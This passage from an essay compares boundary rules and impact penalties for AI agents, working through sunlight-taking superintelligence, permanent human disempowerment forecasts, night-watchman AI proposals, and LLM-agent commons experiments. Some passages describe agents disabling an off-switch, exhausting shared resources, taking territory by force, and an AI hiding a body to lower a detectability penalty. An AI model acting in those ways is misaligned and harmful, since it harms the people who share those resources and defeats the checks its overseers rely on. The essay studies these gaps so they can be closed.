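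Because AUP counts gains, it can penalize taking control of the waterhole in itself. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, one worth 1 point for every step on which the robot controls the waterhole, and another that doesn't involve water and is worth 10 whatever happens. If nobody else is coming, the robot can earn 10 points on the first goal by fencing the hole now and 9 by fencing it one step later, so the penalty for fencing it now is 1/19, or about 0.05. But if travellers would settle at the waterhole on the next step and the robot could never take it afterwards, the robot would earn 0 on the first goal by waiting, and the penalty would be 10/10 = 1.

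AUP therefore gives the largest penalty when the robot takes the water just ahead of other people, which is Rashdall's case. But if the travellers are several steps away, a single-step comparison misses the effect on them. Turner and colleagues describe the same gap for a robot that can disable its off-switch. If the robot could still disable the switch on the next step, disabling it now changes its prospects only slightly, even though waiting longer would lead to shutdown. Inaction rollouts would detect the effect in both cases.

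### Sunlight

The same problem is much larger if a powerful AI is taking the Sun's energy. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) disputes some people's expectation that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He calculates that Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that share of its energy to leave a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18 out of a fortune of $170 billion, which Arnault would hardly miss but has no reason to send.

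People might be able to buy the sunlight, since economists since David Ricardo have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that this doesn't make trade more profitable than taking the weaker country's land. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but many were no longer worth the price of their hay. An AI that cared about people at all would spare Earth, because it would give up so little by doing so, and the size of the solar system would then hardly matter.

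A boundary rule would give the AI some regard for people but probably wouldn't protect their sunlight. The collectors touch nobody, and darkness reaches people through their eyes and skin, the usual channels, so there is no infiltration under Critch's formulas. Sunlight would need a separate requirement. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple agreed with Lakin that clean water and clean air would need them too, and his answer about food sources points the same way.

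Locke's spoilage condition would not help either. Yudkowsky expects such an AI to have at least one goal that it can always serve slightly better by using more energy, so nothing it took would go to waste. Locke thought money had a similar effect among people, because it doesn't rot and, once they agreed to value it, they could accumulate far more possessions than they could use themselves. But his other condition would stop the AI, because people would have no other Sun to use.

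An impact penalty with a very small weight seems enough to protect Earth. Suppose the Sun's whole output is worth 1 point to the AI, and the state description records whether Earth has life as a single yes-or-no feature. If darkening Earth is the AI's only irreversible change, and the simulated futures run long enough to include the deaths, relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 before weighting. Any weight β above about 10⁻⁹ would then make the AI leave the gap.

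But the penalty shrinks with each irreversible change, as it did for the trees. At β = 0.5, an AI that has already made thirty other irreversible yes-or-no changes to the solar system incurs a penalty of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for ending life on Earth, about half of what it gains by closing the gap. Taking planets apart to build the collectors would involve far more than thirty such changes. The designer can prevent this by giving the set of states in which Earth is alive its own weight, but that requires naming Earth's life in advance.

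An AI could also leave people their sunlight and take everything else. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes this as a likely outcome if current AI development continues. In its forecast, AIs that care slightly about human welfare let people live well on comparatively meagre resources and take nearly all the rest of the reachable universe. These AIs never break the boundary rule. People keep what they have today but lose almost everything they could have gained by settling other stars themselves. Nozick's condition permits this because it does not count the lost chance to claim unowned resources, while the strict reading of Locke's condition forbids it.

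### AI that only keeps the peace

Several recent proposals would have a powerful AI enforce only basic protections, much like Dalrymple's night watchman. Eric Neyman arrived at the idea independently in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). Neyman's watchman would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences, but leave ordinary crime to national governments.

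Neyman also gives the watchman a duty to prevent premature claims to space, though claiming an empty galaxy is not an attack on anyone. If England had given the other major powers all of Canada in 1700 in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside Earth, Neyman would not honour that treaty today. Its signatories could not speak for people born later, and they did not understand how much they were giving away. For the same reasons, Neyman thinks that if a country now bought a large part of the universe and launched probes to settle it, the watchman should stop the probes. Neyman has no detailed account of how space should be opened to claims later.

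This duty resembles relative reachability, except that the options it keeps open belong to humanity instead of the agent.

A commenter explained why keeping the peace doesn't settle how unclaimed resources are divided. What people can win in a negotiation depends on what each side gets if the talks fail. On Earth, that fallback could be everyone keeping their present property, without the threat of war. Unclaimed resources have no owners, so the watchman's designer has to choose a fallback for them, and a major power that dislikes the choice may oppose the whole scheme.

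*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, tries to divide space before anyone takes it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040. In its epilogue, everyone receives a share of the universe, which they can sell, and settlers have to follow a few basic rules, such as bans on slavery and torture. One commenter objected that this would hand large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that agreements to live and let live have worked better than religious wars. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the wealth people hold before advanced AI arrives would turn into permanent property rights over cosmic resources.

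Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) would put an enforcing AI on each spacecraft that leaves the solar system, because nobody can promptly punish a theft that happened millions of light-years away. Enforcing property rights would not be enough, because people who can keep whatever they reach first have a reason to burn up the energy of whole stars to get there faster. Forethought is unsure how large this waste would be, but would have the watchman enforce limits on racing. It also lists serious drawbacks: badly chosen rules might be impossible to change later, one bug could affect every settlement if all the watchmen were identical, and the surveillance would probably have to be extensive.

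The first such race may take place within the solar system. *How to make the future better* and *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* both cite the acquisition of resources there as a reason to work on rules for space, and the second discusses what a single country or company could do.

### The case for letting agents take things

Limits on taking also prevent useful work. Locke estimated that an acre of enclosed and cultivated land yields at least ten times as much as an equally fertile acre left wild. A farmer who gets from ten acres what would otherwise take a hundred has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. Nozick adds that private owners can try new ideas without first persuading a committee, and that some will save resources to sell later.

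An impact penalty can't distinguish harmless taking from harmful taking. Nozick's example of harmless taking is a grain of sand from Coney Island, where plenty of others remain. If the state description records every grain separately, a robot that melts one into glass incurs a relative reachability penalty of 0.5, the same as for breaking the neighbour's vase. A penalty weight large enough to protect the vase would then also stop the robot from making glass. If the description records only that the beach has sand, taking the grain incurs no penalty. AUP may likewise penalize a robot for digging a well on unowned land, as it would for clearing the rockfall, even though the well leaves more water for everyone.

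Sometimes even taking the whole supply is harmless. Nozick describes someone who finds a new substance in a remote place, discovers that it treats a disease and takes all of it. Nobody is worse off at first, because nobody else would have had it. The chance that someone else would have found it grows over time, and Nozick suggests that the owner's right might be limited for this reason, much as patents expire. A designer could apply this idea to an inaction baseline by simulating far enough ahead to include other people's discoveries.

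Tests can also directly measure how much an agent will give up to spare something its instructions don't mention. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether language-model agents will use extra fuel to avoid killing animals when the task never refers to the harm. An earlier test, SafeLife, checked whether agents destroyed structures in their path but did not measure what they would give up to avoid it. How much an agent will give up matters more for an unowned thing than for a vase, because no owner can object or ask for compensation.

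## Testing both rules on a shared resource

A village pond is harder to protect than a wild tree, because many people fish in it and no single ordinary catch ruins it. Economists call such a resource a commons. Many agents use it, it is hard to keep anyone out, and overuse can destroy it. The usual examples are fisheries, groundwater and grazing land. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) add irrigation systems and geosynchronous orbit in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*.

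The plain boundary rule lets the parcel robot and every other robot in the village take a fish. Suppose an extra fish is worth 1 point to the household that eats it but reduces the value of the village's later catches by 2 points. If five households share that loss equally, the household that takes the fish gains 1 point and loses 0.4, while the village loses 1 point overall each time. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this pattern famous in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons".

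AI systems have already caused small tragedies of the commons. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions small code-hosting websites that went down because AI crawlers, programs that collect pages for training data, competed to download from them. A single download from a public website crosses no boundary, but the downloads together had the same effect as an attack.

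### Counting pollution as a crossing

Some uses of a commons do enter other people's regions. Chimney smoke ends up in the neighbours' lungs, so a designer might count it as a crossing. But the carbon dioxide the chimney's owner breathes out ends up there too. If every molecule counts, every breath is a crossing, and a robot that follows the rule can't run an engine near people. The commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* who asked how much of a toxin one may give a person also asked about ethanol and the carbon dioxide in one's own breath, and doubted that one convincing rule could cover all such cases. Critch's infiltration formula doesn't supply a limit either, because a factory's regular daily dose of poison adds nothing to the total, just as a stabbing that was certain to happen added nothing.

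Nozick faced the same problem and thought that forbidding all pollution would exclude too much. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he would permit a polluting activity if its benefits exceed its costs, including the cost of the pollution. In practice, this means asking whether the people who benefit would pay enough to compensate the people harmed. His example is a noisy airport that lowers the value of nearby homes. The flights may continue if passengers gain more than the homeowners lose, but the airlines, and through them the passengers, should compensate the homeowners.

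So for pollution, Nozick requires compensation instead of prohibiting the harm. A designer who copies him has to estimate the harm to each victim and arrange payment. Nozick also saw that when a large harm is spread over so many victims that each loses almost nothing, no victim has a reason to sue. He also found it hard to see how a theory of natural rights could draw a principled line between acceptable and unacceptable risks of harm.

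The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard (1982), in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, kept the prohibition but narrowed what it covers. Soot, smoke and bad smells that reach someone's land are trespass, because the owner can perceive them and they interfere with the use of the land. Gases and radiation that nobody can perceive are trespass only if a victim proves beyond reasonable doubt that they did harm and came from a particular emitter. This rule allows breathing without needing a limit in milligrams.

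Rothbard's version has two consequences for AI agents. First, a factory that was already polluting when the surrounding land had no owner acquires a right to keep polluting at that level, so an AI system that started early enough would acquire a similar right to use the air. Second, when a million engines cause harm together, a victim can rarely trace it to one of them. Rothbard acknowledged this difficulty but would not relax the standard of proof. His rule protects innocent emitters, but it also leaves many small polluters free to continue.

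The right numerical limit for each agent depends on how many agents share the resource. Suppose a toxin harms people who drink from a river once the total passes 100 grams a day. A limit of 1 gram per factory is safe with 100 factories but allows ten times the safe total with 1,000. A limit of 0.1 grams is safe with 1,000 factories but needlessly strict for a lone factory on another river. The right limit is the river's capacity divided by the number of factories, so it changes whenever a factory opens, and an agent can't work it out from its own emissions alone.

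### Several robots at one pond

An impact penalty does apply when the pond is emptied. In the earlier scoring, a robot fishing alone received no penalty for the first two fish and a penalty of 0.75 for emptying the pond. Now suppose several robots fish there, each with the same undiscounted relative reachability penalty. Each robot's baseline is the state that would have followed if that robot had done nothing during the step while the others acted as they did.

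| Who takes fish from the full pond of three | Penalty for each robot | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Three robots in turn | 0, 0 and 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Three robots at once | 0.75 each | 2.25 |
| Four robots at once | 0 each | 0 |

The pond ends up permanently empty in every case. When three robots fish in turn, the first two leave a pond that can still refill and the third takes the last fish, so only the third incurs a penalty. If the third is a hungry villager instead, the robots incur no penalty. When three robots fish at once, each could have saved the pond by holding back, so each incurs the full 0.75. When four reach for the three fish at once, none incurs a penalty, because if any one had held back, the other three would still have emptied the pond.

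Raising the weight β doesn't help in the last case, because the penalty is zero whatever its weight. If a fish is worth 1 point and the four robots get 0.75 of a fish each on average, each does better by joining in. There is also a good, stable arrangement when β is above about 1.33. Two robots fish and two hold back, because either of the two holding back would empty the pond by joining and incur a penalty greater than the value of the fish. Which arrangement emerges depends on what each robot expects the others to do. As the stock falls, fewer robots need to fish together to avoid the penalty. With one fish left, if two robots reach for it together, neither is penalized for the loss.

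AUP behaves the same way if one of its auxiliary goals depends on the fish, because it also compares an action with inaction. With a starting-state baseline, the interference problem returns, since even a robot that never went near the pond incurs a penalty of 0.75 when the villagers empty it. If the robots use inaction rollouts and can predict one another's catches, the first two of the three robots that fish in turn also incur a slightly discounted penalty, because either could have left a fish in the pond by holding back. But when four robots fish at once, the penalty is still zero.

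### Learning agents that took territories

Perolat and colleagues simulated a commons that collapsed and recovered as agents learned by trial and error. Twelve agents collect apples on a grid. Apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and once agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare until the game restarts. Each agent learns separately and earns points only for the apples it collects. Agents can also fire a "time-out beam" that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps.

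At first the agents moved almost at random and there were plenty of apples. After about 900 rounds of training, they picked so efficiently that they stripped the grid early in each game, and at its lowest the total harvest was less than half its original level. Later they learned to use the beam on one another, which left fewer agents picking at any moment. The apples recovered, and the harvest slightly passed its original level. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable habits.

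In another version, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It settled in a small area, drove the others out, and harvested there without exhausting the apples, collecting more than they did. Inequality rose on maps with natural regions that an agent could close off.

Something like ownership did help, for the usual economic reason that an agent that keeps others out benefits from its own restraint. But the agents established their territories by force. A boundary rule that protects agents' bodies would have forbidden the beam, and the experiment without the beam suggests that the agents would then have overused the resource. The rule works well on territories that already exist, but it gives agents no peaceful way to create them.

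### Language-model agents that share a resource

Most recent experiments use language models, which can talk and follow instructions. Many build on GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five copies of the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everybody took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. In two other versions, the agents graze sheep on a shared pasture or run factories that pollute 1% of a river for every pallet of goods they produce.

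The best model of the time, GPT-4o, kept the resource from running out for the full twelve months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%, and more than half of the models never did. Several used it up in the first month every time.

GovSim had no owners or penalties, but letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. The resource also lasted significantly longer when a sentence in the prompt told each agent what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, a kind of moral reasoning that the researchers call universalization. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the sentence's wording, which includes the sustainable amount, so the agents didn't have to calculate it.

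Universalization handles the four robots at the pond better than an inaction baseline does. The baseline is what would have happened if this robot alone had held back, and in that case the pond would have died anyway. Universalization compares a world in which all four robots take a fish with one in which all four hold back, so it counts the loss of the whole pond. But it only works if the agents act on that comparison. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer told to maximize its own profit to a group of four agents that had already had three months to settle on a norm, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

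Newer models still exhaust shared resources when supplies are short. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared 60-kilowatt-hour energy reserve that refilled fastest when half full. Each agent ran a household that needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours more each night than it produced, so the group needed 11. The researchers prompted each agent to keep its own electricity on throughout the simulation and warned that heavy use could reduce what the reserve supplied later. The agents couldn't communicate, trade or see what the others took.

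The researchers varied only how fast the reserve refills. When it could replace 11 or more kilowatt-hours a night, the agents of all three model families left it healthy. At 10 and at 9.17, all three drew it down. The researchers measured how far the reserve fell below half full, as a fraction of the half-full level. This gap averaged 0.13 to 0.36 at 10 kilowatt-hours a night and 0.39 to 0.58 at 9.17, where 29 of 30 runs ended with an effectively empty reserve. Almost all the resulting power shortfall came in the second half of the run and fell on the same agents that had caused it.

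The study tested no remedies, but it calculated what purely self-interested households would do if they valued each later round at 95% of the one before. Those households kept the reserve healthy even in the worst shortage, but at 90% they drained it about as badly as the language models did. The calculation is rough because it considers only fixed habits, such as always requesting the same share, but it suggests that patient agents might preserve some commons without owners, penalties or group rules. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10 but made no significant difference to the GPT or Grok models.

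Competition may discourage patience. Willis and colleagues told three models to be either collective or selfish and had them write strategies for several games, including one about a shared stock. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whichever model and attitude earned others more. In larger groups, the users drifted towards selfish strategies and poor results for everyone. The researchers didn't test a remedy, but they intend the method to show designers where one is needed.

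*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested group rules directly. Five agents fish a lake like GovSim's, and each needs seven units a round to stay in the game. They can propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them, and the simulation enforces the ones that pass. When the lake could support everyone, law-making raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75% across eight models, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons.

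When the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents, law-making barely helped. Nobody starved in 2.5% of runs with law-making, while every run without it had starvation. The agents often proposed expelling a member but almost never voted for it. In one replayed vote, a removal law passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the agent who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later. A shared treasury of 100 units helped more than law-making. With it, 11 of 40 runs avoided starvation, and all five agents stayed in ten of those runs.

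A limit is less effective when nobody enforces it. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for a small supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to hold a place in the queue. Some agents repeatedly captured the cheap supply, pushing others into slower service or leaving them with unfinished jobs. Warnings to behave fairly were often not enough when agents could still gain by taking advantage and nothing in the environment prevented it.

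Johnson (2026) found in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that the best approach depends on how scarce the resource is. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to try for a resource that can serve between one and six of them, and it overloads if more try than it can serve. In the simplest population, each agent tries at random with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. This is close to a group rule set by a designer who knows both numbers. This population caused the least overload when the capacity was less than about half the number of agents. Above that, agents that ran different models and learned from experience did better. For example, if seven electric cars share two charging stations, they should all run the same cheap software, but varied models that learn work better if there are five stations.

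Agents can also waste a commons by leaving it unused. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, set up two servers, one of which had just recovered from a failure. In the decisive round, nine agents each had one job left. The recovered server could process six jobs and the other server could process two, so eight jobs could finish. All nine agents saw a record showing that the recovered server worked. Four of the five models sent nearly every job to the recovered server, finished about six and left the other server idle. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and finished fewer than five.

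A rule that divided up the requests gave mixed results. Each agent received a random number, and those with a low number had to use the small server while the rest chose freely. Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from 6.00 finished jobs to 7.33, but GPT-6 Luna fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of the Luna agents that could choose also picked the small server. A rule that told every agent which server to use raised both Haiku and GPT-6.1 Sol to 7.46. Sol and Gemini both reached 7.25 without any rule when each agent received a different number and no instructions about it, but Sol did worse when the whole group received the same number than when it received none.

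Neither a boundary rule nor an impact penalty prevents agents from leaving a shared server idle. Leaving it idle crosses no boundary and rules out no future state, so a group of agents that did nothing would comply fully with both.

### Dividing the commons into owned parts

One remedy is to turn the commons into property, which gives the boundary rule something to protect. This worked for the apples because apples stay where they are, but fish and air move. Fencing can also destroy what makes the resource useful. The village pond regains a fish in any step when nobody takes one, so it can supply one fish every two steps indefinitely. If it is split into three fenced ponds with one fish each, the first catch in each pond empties it permanently, so the sustainable catch drops to none.

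A village can divide the right to fish instead of dividing the pond. Four households could take turns catching one fish every two steps, so each household would get one every eight steps. A boundary rule that covers property would then forbid a robot from fishing out of turn, because it would be taking something that belongs to another household. The same approach works for the river, where each factory could own a share of the 100 grams.

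This leaves the difficult decisions to whoever divides the pond, not to the robot. They have to work out how much the pond can supply, who gets a share, and what happens when a fifth household moves in. If shares go to whoever used the resource first, as Rothbard proposed for polluters, the earliest and fastest agents get them. Unequal rights also carry risks. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) simulates an extreme version, in which one agent may take everything left in a shared pool. A boundary rule would protect that agent's claim as firmly as it protects a fair share.

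### Limits that a group sets for itself

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied people who had managed a commons without dividing it up or handing it to the state. As *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes her book *Governing the Commons* (1990), the resources Hardin had in mind are rarely open to everyone. Communities with a definite membership run them under their own rules, and some irrigation systems, inshore fisheries, alpine pastures and forests have lasted this way for centuries.

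*From Firms to Computation* (2025) lists eight features that Ostrom found the lasting arrangements tend to share. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends. The rules suit local conditions, and the people they affect can help change them. Monitors answer to the users, punishments grow with the seriousness of the offence, and disputes can be settled quickly and cheaply. Outside authorities leave the group free to organize itself, and large systems are built from layers of smaller ones.

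The first feature is a boundary around the group and the pond rather than around a person. A boundary rule could enforce it against outsiders. Inside the group, a limit on the total catch protects the pond, together with people who watch for violations and punish them. The experiments offer limited support for this. GovSim's agents had a norm but no sanctions, and one greedy newcomer did a lot of damage. Rehm's agents had laws that the simulation enforced, and they did better when there was enough for everyone.

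Group limits take a lot of work to run. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* interprets monitoring for AI as the ability to audit training data, model behaviour, and the use of computing power and energy, which requires staff and access. A group can also choose badly. In Rehm's shortage, agents saw that the lake would not feed five but still voted down the laws that would have reduced their number, though few people would want an AI system that passed such laws easily. The whole group survived only when it had extra resources.

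### Sharing out the blame

The remaining option is to keep the impact penalty and calculate it for the group before dividing it among the agents. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, designed a method for robots that do no harm alone but cause trouble together, such as warehouse robots that block a narrow corridor when several carry large shelves through it. A central monitor watches all the robots and calculates a joint penalty R. A second program then divides it:

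bᵢ = ½ · (R* + ε + R − Rᵢ)

Bᵢ = R · bᵢ / Σⱼ bⱼ

Bᵢ is robot i's share of the blame. R* is the largest possible joint penalty, and Rᵢ is the smallest joint penalty that robot i could have achieved by changing only its own part. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. A robot that could have prevented more of the harm receives more of the blame, and the shares always add up to R.

At the pond, R is 0.75 whenever at least three robots fish at once. With three robots, any one of them could have reduced R to zero, so each has bᵢ = 0.75 and a share of 0.25. With four, no single robot could have changed R, so each has bᵢ = 0.375 and a share of 0.1875. The method removes both faults of the plain penalty, which penalized three robots a total of 2.25 for a loss of 0.75 and did not penalize four robots at all.

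But smaller shares are weaker deterrents. With three robots, β now has to exceed 4 before a robot gives up a fish worth 1 point, compared with 1.33 under the plain penalty. With four robots, deterrence is weaker still, because holding back no longer clears a robot of blame. If one holds back and the other three empty the pond, its share is still 0.11, since the formula gives every robot some blame for a joint harm. Fishing raises that share only to 0.19, so the robot joins in unless β is above about 9. Bystanders dilute the blame further. If three robots empty the pond while ten others watch, the ten together receive more than 60% of the blame.

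Rustagi and Saisubramanian's robots put the task first, like the parcel robot with a slack of 0, and use blame only to choose among equally good ways of doing it. That suits a warehouse, where a robot can often take another corridor and do its task just as well. It wouldn't protect the pond from robots whose task is to catch fish.

Blame assignment worked well on tasks where a harmless alternative exists. Two real robots also had to make deliveries on a map that made some side effects unavoidable. Without correction, they spent 40% of their time in harmful states. A modified version of a standard method, which penalizes each robot based on the difference its own behaviour makes, reduced this only to 39%. Blame assignment, extended with a learned model that predicts blame in new situations, reduced it to 10%. In simulations with 25 robots, changing the behaviour of only some of them removed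 much of the harm. The calculation took 4 minutes for 100 simulated underwater robots and more than three hours for 100 robots in a simulated kitchen.

The main drawback is the monitor, which has to observe every agent and needs a definition of bad joint outcomes in advance. A company can build one for its own warehouse. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes that situation from environments that several organizations share under agreed rules and from the open internet, where agents meet with no central authority. In the latter two settings, an agent that restrains itself loses out to agents that take more, so limits on a shared resource need enforcement that no single organization can provide.

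## Testing both rules on effects nobody experiences

When a pond is empty or a waterhole has a locked fence around it, somebody eventually suffers and can complain. Changes that nobody ever perceives can still differ greatly from one another, as three trips by the parcel robot show.

In the unknown crystal case, the robot shatters a crystal in a sealed cave on one of its trips. Nobody knew the crystal existed, nobody will ever enter the cave, and the loss affects nobody's life.

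In the hidden spring case, the robot is on another trip when its weight cracks a layer of rock, and an underground spring that nobody has discovered drains away. The villagers would have found the spring during a drought twenty years later. Instead they dig, find dry rock and move away, never learning that there had been water.

In the treasured crystal case, the villagers do know of a crystal, because a geologist once lowered a camera through a crack. They have agreed to leave the cave sealed, and they like knowing that the crystal is there. The robot breaks it, but they don't find out and go on liking the thought that it is there.

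A plain boundary rule permits all three acts, and an impact penalty penalizes only changes to what its state description or auxiliary goals include. Neither rule distinguishes the cases by whether anyone loses an option or cares about the thing affected, so the designer has to decide which cases should count.

### Impact as something that happens to agents

On the website TurnTrout, Turner argues that a change like the unknown crystal is not an impact. Researchers, including Turner, had assumed that impact is mainly about how much the state of the world changes. Turner once thought it was closely related to change in the identity of objects. On that theory, turning a vase red is an impact, but losing your keys or being locked in a room barely counts as one.

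Several thought experiments support the newer view. Turner predicts that a $20,000 bonus would feel like just as big a deal if you had no idea what anything was made of, so the feeling doesn't depend on a detailed picture of the world. Now suppose a physics textbook convinces you that love can't exist because there are only particles. Turner went through a similar crisis and remembers being unsure what was a big deal. The physical world hadn't changed, but Turner no longer knew whether anything was worth attaining.

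In the last example, somebody jumbles stars that people can never reach. A probe could in principle do this, because space is expanding and there are galaxies that a fast enough probe could reach but from which no news could ever return. The state of the world would change enormously, but it wouldn't matter to us. Turner concludes that "impact is a thing that happens to agents". One could reply that impact is a loss of access to states of the world, weighted by how much people care about each. Turner considers this the same theory, made more complicated.

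In an earlier post on TurnTrout, Turner divides impact into value impact, which matters only to agents with particular goals, and objective impact, which matters to agents whatever their goals. He imagines robots called Pebblehoarders, who live on the planet Pebblia and value collections of pebbles. If all their pebbles turned into obsidian blocks, which they consider worthless, it would be a catastrophe for them, but humans would hardly care except for its effect on their relations with the robots. If humans were being tortured on a distant planet, people would want to help but the Pebblehoarders wouldn't. Both events have value impact. An asteroid hitting Earth has objective impact because it matters to everyone there, including any Pebblehoarders, who couldn't hoard pebbles if they were dead.

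Objective impact in this sense is local. Finding $100 helps almost anyone who finds it, but it matters little to the rest of the universe. Readers of *Value Impact*, the post that introduces the division, asked where to draw the line. One reply said that natural events tend to affect either nearly all possible agents or hardly any. Another reader pointed out that cash would be useless on Pebblia if its economy ran on pebbles, so even objective impact depends on agents' shared surroundings.

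In these terms, draining the hidden spring has an objective impact on the villagers, since nearly any goal they might have is harder to pursue without water. Destroying the treasured crystal has an impact on them if they want it to exist, because that is now impossible, but not if they only want the pleasure of believing it exists. Shattering the unknown crystal has no impact on any human.

Turner's evidence is weaker for the spring than for the stars, because the thought experiments are about how big a deal something feels, and the villagers feel nothing about a spring they never knew of. Their loss counts only because the theory measures what agents can attain, which can fall without anyone noticing.

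### Scoring the stars with AUP

Turner's method isn't fully consistent with Turner's argument. Turner and colleagues tested the method with auxiliary goals that each assigned a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state. If the states include the stars, the rewards depend on the stars too.

Suppose an agent can irreversibly change the vase, the tree, the crystal and the arrangement of some unreachable stars. Each has two conditions, so there are 16 states. The agent is patient enough to ignore a few steps of delay, so for each goal it goes to the best state it can still reach and stays there. The best of n random rewards between 0 and 1 is n/(n+1) on average.

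If the agent does nothing at this step, it can still reach all 16 states, and its best reward averages 16/17. After it scrambles the stars, it can reach only 8, and the average is 8/9. AUP divides the difference by the prospects from doing nothing, so with many goals the penalty is close to

(16/17 − 8/9) ÷ (16/17) = 1/18

or about 0.056. Breaking the vase also leaves 8 states, so it carries the same penalty. If the goals ignore the stars, there are 8 states to begin with and 4 after the vase breaks, and the same formula gives 0.1.

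| What the random goals depend on | Scramble the stars | Break the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Vase, tree, crystal and stars | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Vase, tree and crystal | 0 | 0.10 |

If the goals include the stars, the agent is as careful with the stars as with the neighbour's vase, and the vase has little more than half the protection it would otherwise have. AUP therefore follows Turner's account of impact, which concerns what happens to people, only if somebody has already kept the stars out of the goals. This doesn't refute the account.

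Turner and colleagues defend using random goals by arguing that preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals often preserves the ability to pursue the correct one, even if nobody knows what that is. This is plausible for factory equipment, because damaging it interferes with many goals at once. The argument fails for unreachable stars, which by assumption don't affect anything people could want to do.

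In the discussion of Stuart Armstrong's bucket example, Turner gave another answer. When the agent can't see the whole state, AUP's goals are defined over the agent's observations. An agent that will never receive information about the stars would then incur no penalty for scrambling them, but it would also incur none for draining a spring it had never detected.

### State descriptions with too much detail

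A complete description of the village would contain far more irrelevant features than a few stars. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge for any measure of low impact. Everything an AI does or doesn't do leaves particles in different places, and the differences grow with time. But it matters little, for example, if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been.

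Relative reachability fails at this level of detail. Suppose the robot takes one step and stirs the air. If the molecules never settle into an arrangement they could have had with the robot standing still, then the robot can no longer reach any of the exact states it could have reached from the baseline. The penalty is the number of those states divided by the number of all states. Smashing the vase or killing a villager also puts all of those states out of reach, so all three acts carry the same penalty, whatever the weight β.

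AUP with random goals has a similar problem. One contributor to *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a discussion that Turner started, expected such goals to mostly reward particular configurations of air molecules. If the agent can't perceive molecules, it can't distinguish states that differ only in the molecules' positions, and neither can people. But people also can't perceive some poisonous gases, which a designer would want the agent to detect.

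Another contributor was more pessimistic. A computer that does anything important gives off heat, which changes the weather, and it changes people's schedules, so they meet at different times and have different children. An impact measure that ignores these effects needs a description of the world very close to the one people use when they judge which worlds are better. The contributor suspected that a designer who could build such a description could teach the AI human values and drop the impact measure.

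The contributor who brought up the air molecules thought that choosing goals by hand could still be easier than teaching values in general. A goal that rewards the presence of vases becomes harder to satisfy when the robot breaks one, even though every molecule follows a different path in each future. But effects that nobody could foresee remain a difficulty, because if the designer exempts them, the agent may have an incentive to cause them on purpose.

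Armstrong and Levinstein also considered measuring how hard it would be to detect that an AI had ever been active. They suggest that if no record remains of a nineteenth-century Londoner, that person very likely had a low impact. In their measure, an ideal observer receives randomly chosen data about the world some time after the AI starts, say fifty years. R is the share of the data the observer needs before "the AI was on" fits ten times better, or ten times worse, than "the AI was off". As they write the formula, R rises as the AI gets harder to detect, so a designer has to reverse it before subtracting it as a penalty.

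Unlike the other measures, this one distinguishes the unknown crystal from the hidden spring. A few shards in a cave leave almost no trace in a random sample of the world, whereas an abandoned village leaves many. An AI that could foresee the drought would therefore incur a much larger penalty for the spring. But the measure would also give a tiny penalty for killing a hermit whom nobody knew, and it would reward the AI for hiding the body. The forgotten Londoner may have had a long and happy life, and that is an effect somebody experienced.

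### The last person and the living world

If impact happens only to agents, a machine that outlives every agent can burn down a forest without having any impact. Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan) argued against a similar conclusion in 1973. In his example, the last survivor of a collapsed world kills every plant and animal he can, and the killing can be painless. Lamb (2018) quotes and analyses the example in *The Last Man*.

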